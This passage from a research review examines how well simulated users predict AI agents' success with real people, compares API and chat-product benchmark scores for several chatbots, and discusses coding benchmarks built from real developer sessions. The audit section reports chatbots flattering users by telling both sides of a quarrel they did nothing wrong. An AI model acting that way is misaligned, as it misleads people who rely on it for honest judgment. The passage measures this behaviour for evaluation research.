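Zhou and colleagues also had language models fill in the participants' questionnaire for the same conversations. GPT-5.1's ratings of how human the agent seemed were on average 1.11 points higher than people's on a three-point scale, and its ratings of whether the customer would use the agent again were 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task. The higher ratings are consistent with the earlier home-assistant study, in which people who only read the conversations minded misunderstandings less than the participants did.

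### Telling a simulator to act like a person

Zhou and colleagues tried to reduce these differences by describing them to the simulator, using GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. The new prompt told the simulator to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask questions, push back and show frustration after errors.

| | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages (%) | 11.0 | 44.0 | 28.0 |
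| Customer's words that come in the first two messages (%) | 32.0 | 43.0 | 38.0 |
| Uncertain messages (%) | 6.0 | 7.0 | 13.0 |
| Emotional messages (%) | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Messages with a long dash (%) | 1.7 | 59.0 | 73.0 |
| Calibration error (points) | – | 18 | 29 |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The simulator became less polite and less forthcoming, as intended, but it also became too uncertain and showed less emotion. Its predictions of the agent's success got worse too. Zhou and colleagues rightly call this a small first attempt, and another prompt might work better. But without checking a simulator against people, a developer can't assume that a more detailed description of human behaviour will improve it.

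### Eighteen tasks in four countries

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested shop tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. GPT-4o was the agent throughout. They first ran all 115 tasks with four models simulating the customer. The agent succeeded in 67.0 per cent of conversations with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8 per cent with GPT-4o, 71.3 per cent with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

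Each figure averages only three runs, so the exact size of the nine-point spread is uncertain. But the spread is large enough to mislead a developer who updates the simulator and the agent together, because the agent could appear to improve when only the simulated customers had become easier to serve.

To choose tasks for the human study, Seshadri and colleagues ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They picked three tasks that had succeeded in none of the five runs, three that had succeeded in one, and so on up to five, for a total of 18. They recruited nine groups of people, one of 22 and the others of about 40 each, and each person did four tasks.

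The agent succeeded 45.2 per cent of the time with the US participants, compared with a simulated average of 50 per cent that was set by the choice of tasks. The calibration error was 15.1 points. On the hardest tasks, where every simulated run had failed, the agent succeeded with people 30.8 per cent of the time. Where three of five simulated runs had succeeded, it succeeded with people only 39.0 per cent of the time. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulators understate success on the hardest tasks and overstate it on moderately difficult ones.

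### How chance affects the calibration error

Five runs are too few to establish how hard a task is. If an agent's true success rate on a task is 20 per cent, it will fail all five runs 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵). The task then gets a simulated score of zero and counts as one of the hardest. If the agent also succeeds with people 20 per cent of the time, the simulator seems to understate success by 20 points, although the true rates are identical. Likewise, an agent can succeed in all five runs by luck, and the simulator then seems to overstate its success.

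Scoring the chosen tasks on new simulated runs would remove this bias, but Seshadri and colleagues appear to use the same five runs to set the difficulty and to calculate the simulated score. The effect could be large. If true success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, tasks that failed all five runs would have an average true rate of 14 per cent, and tasks that succeeded in all five would average 86 per cent. With three tasks at each level, even people who behaved exactly like the simulator would produce an average calibration error of about 11 points.

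Chance could therefore account for much of the 15.1 points. The success rate with people on the hardest tasks is 30.8 per cent, well above 14 per cent, so simulators may understate success there. However, three tasks are weak evidence for a general rule.

Seshadri and colleagues later repeated the simulated runs with a prompt that limited polite phrases, and 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level. They take this as evidence that difficulty depends on the simulator's prompt. But under the same assumption about true success rates, about 11 tasks would be expected to move even with an unchanged prompt. Zhou and colleagues largely avoid this problem by averaging over all 31 simulators to set each task's difficulty.

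### Differences between groups of customers

The differences between groups of people are more convincing, because every group's tasks came from the same set of 18. The US participants described themselves as either white speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English.

| US participants | Agent's success (%) | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
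| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6 | 11.7 |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4 | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1 | 14.5 |
| African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4 | 20.5 |

The 11-point difference in success between the two dialect groups remained significant after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the difference was almost 19 points, but one of the two groups compared had only 22 people. The study can't separate the effect of dialect from that of other differences between the groups, because every participant in one was white and every participant in the other was Black.

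A single simulator can't represent both groups. The agent's average success rate with the simulator was 50 per cent, close to the result for speakers of Standard American English, so a developer would not have seen that the agent was serving the other group worse. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the success rate was 46.2 per cent in India, 43.7 in Nigeria and 43.5 in Kenya, but the differences between countries were not significant.

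Seshadri and colleagues also gave the simulator a typical name and a city from each of the three countries outside the US. The calibration error fell by 7.9 points for Indian participants but rose by 8.6 for Kenyans. Much of both shifts could be due to chance, because the researchers sorted the tasks again after each change, using five new runs. Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared 100,000 pairs of human and simulated chatbot conversations in *Real or Robotic?* and found that the simulators were best at imitating people who already wrote like a language model.

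Simulated and human customers also led to different kinds of failure. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with each type of customer and judged who was responsible. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9 per cent of the failures with simulated customers but only 24.5 per cent of those with humans. They blamed the customer alone for 40.0 per cent of the simulated failures and 62.2 per cent of the human ones. A developer who studied only the simulated conversations would work on the agent's mistakes and learn less about how it should handle a customer who leaves something out.

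### Customers without an order

The people in both studies were also role-playing. They had no water bottle to return, and the researchers gave them scripts that specified what to ask for. Both studies therefore compared simulators with role-playing participants, not with prospective users.

Some of the customers' mistakes may come from the scripts. In one shop task, the customer has to ask about splitting a payment, then cancelling the most expensive item, then switching everything to cheaper options, and finally cancelling the order. If a participant skips a step, the task may fail. A real customer with only $1,131 left on a credit card would probably remember what they needed, or would settle for a different solution that the program would mark wrong.

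Other features of the studies probably made participants easier to serve than real customers. Seshadri and colleagues gave everyone an opening line with the right email address, so nobody had to remember which account they had used. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5 check how well each participant had played the role and filled in the questionnaire, and kept only the conversations that passed. Of the 51 conversations that one of the researchers checked by hand, GPT-5 had rejected 15, six of which the researcher considered good. This filter removes careless work, but it may also remove some of the confusion and impatience of real customers.

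On the Let's Go bus line, recruited callers completed more of their calls than passengers did. If the same were true of shops and airlines, simulators would overstate success by more than these studies suggest. But a real customer may know their order better than a participant knows a script. The agent's 63.6 per cent success rate with participants could therefore be higher or lower than its rate with real customers.

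The studies also do not show whether simulators rank agents correctly, because each tested only one agent with people. Zhou and colleagues repeated five of the simulations with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, but did not test it with people.

### Whether simulators rank assistants correctly

The best evidence on ranking comes from *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), which tested nine assistants and collected 909 conversations. In these, 107 crowd workers got help with a maths problem or a piece of writing and then rated the assistant. The workers could choose a problem or topic that interested them, which gave them slightly more of a stake than a script would.

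GPT-4o then played the users and also rated the assistants in the simulated conversations. The researchers grouped the conversations by assistant and by either difficulty or type of document, which gave 27 groups, and compared the average ratings. With a basic prompt, the rank correlation between simulated and human ratings was 0.61 for maths and 0.55 for writing. Adding a profile of each user, with details such as message length and how they gave feedback, raised the correlations to 0.77 and 0.70. In maths conversations, simulated users wrote about 90 words per message without profiles and 24 with them, while people wrote 16.

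Some of the remaining disagreement comes from the automatic rater, GPT-4o. When it rated the human conversations, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.83 for maths and 0.89 for writing. In maths, therefore, using simulated users reduced accuracy only a little further.

The results are encouraging, but the test favoured the simulators. GPT-4o wrote each profile from the same conversation the simulator was then supposed to match. A student who had a poor tutor may have complained a lot, and a profile that mentions the complaints gives the simulator information about the tutor. The nine assistants also ranged from GPT-4o to much weaker models, and for writing help people rated all but the two weakest similarly. A developer choosing between two good assistants needs a simulator that can detect smaller differences.

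Cost is a strong argument for simulators. Dou and colleagues spent $5.33 on each human conversation about maths, $6.50 on each one about writing, and about 10 cents on each simulated one. Yao and colleagues say that even a simulator's lapses can be realistic. Their simulated customer once accepted a lamp without checking its features, as a hurried shopper might.

### Judging and training better simulators

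Other researchers test how human a simulator seems, separately from whether it predicts anything. In *MIRRORBENCH*, Hathidara, Yu and colleagues (2026) had six models reproduce the user's side of 795 real conversations from four collections. Claude 4 Sonnet compared the results with the originals and rated Gemini 2.5 Pro and itself the most human-like.

That ranking depends partly on the judge. When Hathidara and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the simulator and changed only the judge, its score for similarity to real users ranged from about 0.45 to 0.81 out of 1, and GPT-4o gave itself the highest score. Claude Sonnet 4's similarity scores correlated with those of human experts at 0.61 to 0.70, so they do contain real information. But Zhou and colleagues, who counted behaviours instead of asking a model, gave Claude Sonnet 4 an index of 62.0, compared with 71.2 for GPT-4o. The tasks also differed,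 so a simulator that sounds natural in general chat may still behave unusually as a shop customer.

A different approach is to train a model on users' messages. Language models are normally trained to be assistants, which may be why they behave in such an orderly way when simulating customers. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, used WildChat, a large collection of conversations between a public chatbot and people who had their own reasons for using it. These people's first messages revealed 56 per cent of what they wanted, compared with 70 to 77 per cent for two ordinary assistant models playing users. Earlier models trained on users' messages sounded more natural but tended to wander off the task.

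Gul and colleagues trained their user simulator, UserLM-2.0, with one reward for conveying everything the user wanted and another for fooling a detector that had learned to distinguish real users from simulated ones. They retrained the detector every 25 steps because the simulator otherwise settled on one narrow style that fooled it. When a language model replaced the detector as the judge of naturalness during training, only 14 or 25 per cent of the resulting conversations passed as natural, depending on the method, compared with 42 per cent when training included no reward for naturalness.

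Gul and colleagues call a simulated conversation valid if it sounds natural, avoids basic errors such as switching roles, covers at least 80 per cent of what the user wanted and ends properly.

| Who plays the user | Valid conversations (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with a prompt | 6.7 |
| SFTUser-14B, the best earlier trained model | 14.1 |
| UserLM-2.0 | 46.2 |
| Real users | 80.2 |

This is a large improvement, but the standard for naturalness is lenient because a conversation passes if any one of three detectors classifies it as real. The strictest detector gave UserLM-2.0's conversations an average probability of 9 per cent of being real, compared with 96 per cent for real ones. UserLM-2.0 also performs poorly on complicated requests. When the user wanted seven separate things, 13 per cent of its conversations were valid, compared with 82 per cent of real ones.

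Gul and colleagues trained and tested UserLM-2.0 only on chatbot conversations, without a database or tools. They measured how closely it resembles human users, but not whether an assistant gets similar scores with UserLM-2.0 and with people. The two were only weakly related in Zhou and colleagues' results, which is a good reason to test the scores separately.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the agents' ranking holds. The closer two agents' success rates are, the larger that set must be. If both succeed about 65 per cent of the time, a five-point lead reaches twice its standard error only after about 730 human conversations per agent. At Dou and colleagues' prices, these would cost roughly $4,000 to $5,000 per agent.

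## Test access and the product people use: an audit of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

Developers usually run tests like τ-bench through an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send text to a model and receive the reply. Most people use the same models through a website or app. Wang and colleagues put identical questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini both ways to test whether API scores also hold for the product.

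### What a chat product adds

A tester who uses the API controls most of what the model receives. A chat product adds instructions from the company, known as a system prompt, which users normally don't see. It may also add details from the user's earlier conversations or let the model search the web. The company decides how long the model reasons and how random its replies are, and it may filter what the model writes. It can also give different accounts different versions of a model, for example to test a change on some customers first.

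### The same questions by both routes

Between March and May 2026, Wang and colleagues tested seven systems: GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Thinking, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and Gemini 3 Flash in its Fast and Thinking settings. Six of their nine benchmarks are widely used exams, from which they took 858 of 28,659 questions. The other three test for social stereotypes (BBQ), expert knowledge (AA-Omniscience) and flattery (AITA).

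AITA uses posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each post has a second version that reverses the roles, so that the writer is now at fault. A model fails if it tells both writers that they did nothing wrong.

A program typed each question into the websites instead of pasting it, because one site turned long pasted text into an attachment. It waited until every browser and API session was ready, then sent the question through the websites and the APIs within seconds of each other. Each question went through each route five times. The researchers switched off memory, web search and other tools, except for Gemini's web search, which they couldn't switch off, so they asked Gemini not to search. They removed the formatting from replies before scoring them.

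The table gives average scores for the seven systems. The last column shows how closely the two routes agreed on the systems' ranking.

| Benchmark | API (%) | Chat product (%) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (science exams) | 99.0 | 98.6 | 0.32 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 98.7 | 97.0 | 0.07 |
| HellaSwag (completing a description) | 94.4 | 93.5 | 0.75 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 94.7 | 93.2 | 0.11 |
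| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 92.0 | 89.1 | 0.96 |
| WinoGrande (working out who or what is meant) | 93.8 | 88.5 | 0.50 |
| BBQ (stereotypes) | 93.3 | 91.1 | 0.46 |
| AA-Omniscience (expert knowledge) | 49.9 | 46.0 | 0.96 |
| AITA (flattery) | 79.1 | 67.2 | 0.50 |

All seven systems scored lower on average in the chat product than through the API. The overall gap was 3.4 percentage points (95 per cent interval 1.2 to 5.6), and the gap for individual systems ranged from 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash Thinking to 4.6 for GPT 5.4 Thinking. AITA accounts for more than a third of the overall gap, and the average gap on the other eight benchmarks is about 2.4 points. Some individual scores were higher in the chat product. For example, GPT 5.3 Instant scored two to three points higher in ChatGPT on HellaSwag and BBQ.

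AITA is also the closest of the nine to something people ask a chatbot. Claude Haiku 4.5 sided with both writers in 27 per cent of pairs through the API and 56 per cent in the chat product. A developer who tested only the API would have underestimated the problem in the chat product by about half.

The chat products were also less consistent. Two attempts at the same question were both right or both wrong 94.8 per cent of the time in the chat products, compared with 96.9 per cent through the API. The inconsistency was worst for GPT 5.4 Thinking on WinoGrande, where its accuracy fell from 94 per cent through the API to 75 per cent in ChatGPT. The size of that fall varied between the five runs, with a standard deviation of about 11 points. Chance variation in the answers to 133 questions would produce about 3, so something else probably changed between runs, perhaps the version of the model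 that ChatGPT used. Wang and colleagues found no significant differences between accounts, but they tested this on BBQ and without GPT 5.4 Thinking.

They also say that switching from the API to the chat product can lower scores as much as going back a full model version. This is misleading, because they averaged the size of the differences between versions and ignored their direction. GPT 5.4 Instant differed from GPT 5.3 Instant by 4.5 points on average, but it was worse on eight of the nine benchmarks, so going back a version would usually have raised the score.

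### Whether the rankings held

The average rank correlation of 0.52 is less alarming than it looks for anyone who chooses a chatbot from a leaderboard, because the lowest correlations come from benchmarks on which all the systems did about equally well. On MMLU, the API scores ranged from 93.0 to 96.4 per cent, a gap of only three or four answers out of 96 questions. The correlation was 0.96 on AA-Omniscience, where the API scores ranged from 14 to 63 per cent.

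When systems are ranked by the average of their nine scores, the API and chat-product rankings have a correlation of about 0.93, because only neighbouring systems change places. Someone choosing by overall score would therefore have lost little by relying on the API. Relying on a single benchmark was riskier. On WinoGrande, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Haiku 4.5 by five points through the API but trailed it slightly in the chat product.

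### Making the API behave like the product

Wang and colleagues next added system prompts to their API requests, using publicly circulated versions that may be incomplete or out of date. The table gives averages over the nine benchmarks for the five systems in this experiment.

| System | API (%) | API with system prompt (%) | Chat product (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 86.0 | 80.3 | 83.9 |
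| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 89.7 | 86.8 | 84.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.5 | 90.5 | 87.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.8 | 87.1 | 84.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 91.0 | 85.3 | 86.6 |

The researchers conclude that the prompts don't close the gap in accuracy. This is true of individual benchmarks such as HellaSwag, where GPT 5.3 Instant fell to 63 per cent with the prompt but scored 91 per cent in ChatGPT. On average, though, the prompts lowered the GPT and Gemini scores by 3 to 6 points, so hidden instructions may explain part of the gap for those systems, though apparently not for Claude. The prompts also made the API about as inconsistent as the chat products.

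Other settings mattered less. Changing the randomness of the replies made no significant difference in any of eight comparisons, and changing the amount of reasoning made a significant difference in only one of eight.

The companies don't reveal exactly which version of a model answers in the chat product, so the researchers couldn't confirm that the chat product and the API used the same one. A difference in version could explain some or all of the gap. The researchers also used paid accounts and turned off features that many people use. With web search on, the chat products would probably have done better on AA-Omniscience, perhaps better than the bare API.

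The questions were still exam items, each complete in one message. The ARC prompts began with 25 worked examples, which hardly anyone would type into ChatGPT. Using such prompts lets the audit isolate the effect of access well, but it can't show how the products handle users' own requests.

### Chat benchmarks made from real requests

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected a million conversations containing such requests for *WildChat* by offering free use of ChatGPT to people who agreed to be recorded. Many of these requests are part of a longer conversation, unlike the search queries in Natural Questions.

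*WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) turned 1,024 of the conversations into test tasks. The system receives a logged conversation up to one of the user's messages and writes the next reply. GPT-4 Turbo then grades the reply using a checklist for that task. One user wanted a "beautiful and poetic" essay of more than 1,200 words on a G20 summit, with ancient Indian historical references, and the checklist has a question about each requirement.

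Lin and colleagues compared the results with those of Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors judge models. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a visitor types a request and sees replies from two unnamed models. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one model, a tie or "both are bad", and learns the models' names only after voting. In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), Chiang, Zheng and colleagues reported 240,000 votes, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) put the total at over 3 million.

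Arena converts the votes into ratings. On the usual scale, ignoring ties, a model with rating R₁ beats one with rating R₂ with probability 1/(1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)). In May 2024, GPT-4o was rated 1293 on difficult English requests and GPT-4 Turbo 1251, so visitors would prefer GPT-4o about 56 per cent of the time.

These are the correlations between Arena ratings and four automatic scores:

| Score | Source of the tasks | Top 6 models | All 14 models |
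|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench, replies compared in pairs | Chatbot users | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| WildBench, replies graded singly | Chatbot users | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Arena-Hard | Arena visitors | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | Mostly researchers | 0.87 | 0.95 |

AlpacaEval contains requests as simple as "What is the capital of Australia?", yet it predicted the Arena ratings of all 14 models about as well as WildBench did. WildBench predicted the ratings better among the six strongest models, where a developer most needs help choosing, but six models are too few to establish how much better.

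Arena is also an imperfect standard. Its visitors bring their own requests to live systems, as callers to the Let's Go bus line did. But they can vote before running the code or following the advice, and some may come to try out the models rather than get something done.

### Coding requests as developers write them

Most tests of coding assistants have used complete task descriptions. In SWE-bench, the best-known example, the assistant receives a report of a fault in a real program and must fix the fault without further help. The fix counts as successful if it passes the program's own tests.

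Real sessions look quite different. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had installed a tool that records their work with coding assistants. The most common specific request was for help understanding existing code (18 per cent of messages, compared with 12 per cent for writing new code). In sessions with Claude Code, which most of the developers used, they interrupted it or objected to its work on half of their turns, while it stopped to ask them a question on only about 3 per cent.

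Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a vague request replaces the full task description in *SWE-INTERACT*. They took 75 tasks from three coding benchmarks and had a language model play the developer. The model imitates the most common type of user in SWE-chat, who writes short messages, inspects the code and adds requirements one at a time. The final program has to pass the same checks as in the original benchmarks.

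| Model | Full description (%) | Vague request and simulated developer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7 | 26.7 |
| GPT 5.5 | 48.0 | 24.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3 | 17.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3 | 14.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3 | 18.8 |

The two best models lost about half their successes. Sonnet 4.6 rose from last place to third, but a single run of 75 tasks has a standard error of about five points, so its new position could easily be due to chance. Kimi K2.6 usually submitted its work after the first correction, before the developer had stated everything.

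The experiment changes the wording of the request and the number of turns together, so it can't separate their effects. The developer's manner seems to matter less than either. Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 still solved only 29.3 per cent with a plainer simulated user who gives the requirements when asked. The simulator also caused some failures. When Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT 5.5 classify the causes of 287 failures, about 12 per cent of its labels were for requirements that the simulated developer had never mentioned.

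The best model can also depend on how many turns the developer is willing to take. In *UserSWE*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested 11 coding assistants on 72 tasks with a simulated developer whose style they based on 20,859 real sessions. Claude Fable 5.1 solved the most tasks in one turn, 31.9 per cent. After eight turns GPT-6 Astra led with 81.9 per cent, and Claude Opus 5 led at most points in between. A single-turn test would have missed these changes in ranking.

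### Why a new system can't replay an old conversation

All these coding tests simulate the developer, although recordings of real developers exist. Recorded messages respond to what the original assistant did, so they may not fit what a new assistant does. Suppose a developer asks for a wrong price on a website to be corrected, the assistant edits the wrong page, and the developer writes "no, the checkout page". A new assistant that edited the checkout page straight away would still be told it had made that mistake. If it asked which currency to use, the recording would contain no answer.

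WildBench avoids the mismatch by keeping the original chatbot's replies in the conversation and testing only the next reply. This has the same weakness as scoring recorded booking dialogues turn by turn. The user's last message may also be a reaction to a mistake the new system would not have made.

*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead built a simulated user from each recording, using what the developer wanted and what had prompted each later message. After every turn, the simulated user checks the new assistant's work and either stays silent or sends a message that fits it. It need not mention a requirement the assistant has already met.

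Four human judges could not reliably tell these simulated users from the real ones, and mistook the simulated user for the real one 46 per cent of the time. But the simulators expressed only 71 to 74 per cent, on the researchers' weighted measure, of what the original developers had asked for. They also can't interrupt an assistant while it is working, as the developers in SWE-chat did on 4.5 per cent of turns.

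The results give some support to choosing a model by its success rate. Claude Opus 4.8 solved the most tasks (63 per cent) and needed the least correction, while MiniMax-2.7 solved the fewest (40 per cent) and needed the most. Across seven models, the correlation between success and the amount of correction was −0.92.

### Who is missing from the logs

Wu, Zhao and colleagues turned only 109 of their initial 11,260 sessions into tasks. They kept sessions with a clear goal, a public code repository they could restore and a result they could check. These criteria excluded conversations in which the developer only wanted to understand the code, although that is the most common specific request in SWE-chat.

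WildBench is selective too. Lin and colleagues removed conversations that weren't in English or had more than five turns, messages of fewer than ten tokens (words or parts of words), and tasks that three models all rated as easy. A question like "is 38.5 a fever" would be excluded, even though the person asking needs a correct answer. These filters help distinguish strong models, but they make the scores a poor estimate of how often a chatbot helps its users.

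The people in WildChat were unusual even before any filtering. *Trust No Bot* (2024) points out that free access in exchange for data may attract people with sensitive or forbidden requests. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that some users may have had low incomes or lived in countries that ban ChatGPT. It also cites research showing that heavy users dominate WildChat more than they do a sample of Microsoft's Bing Copilot conversations. Nobody can properly check who the users were, because they are anonymous. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used scrambled internet addresses to link conversations that might come from the same person, and removed 3,099 addresses that accounted for 677,000 conversations.

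SWE-chat covers developers who work on public projects and choose to publish their sessions, so it leaves out companies' private code and probably most beginners. It may also miss sessions that developers gave up on. Baumann and colleagues had a language model rate each recorded session's success from 0 to 100, and the average was 73.2. If the missing abandoned sessions made up a fifth of all sessions and each scored zero, the average would be 58.6.
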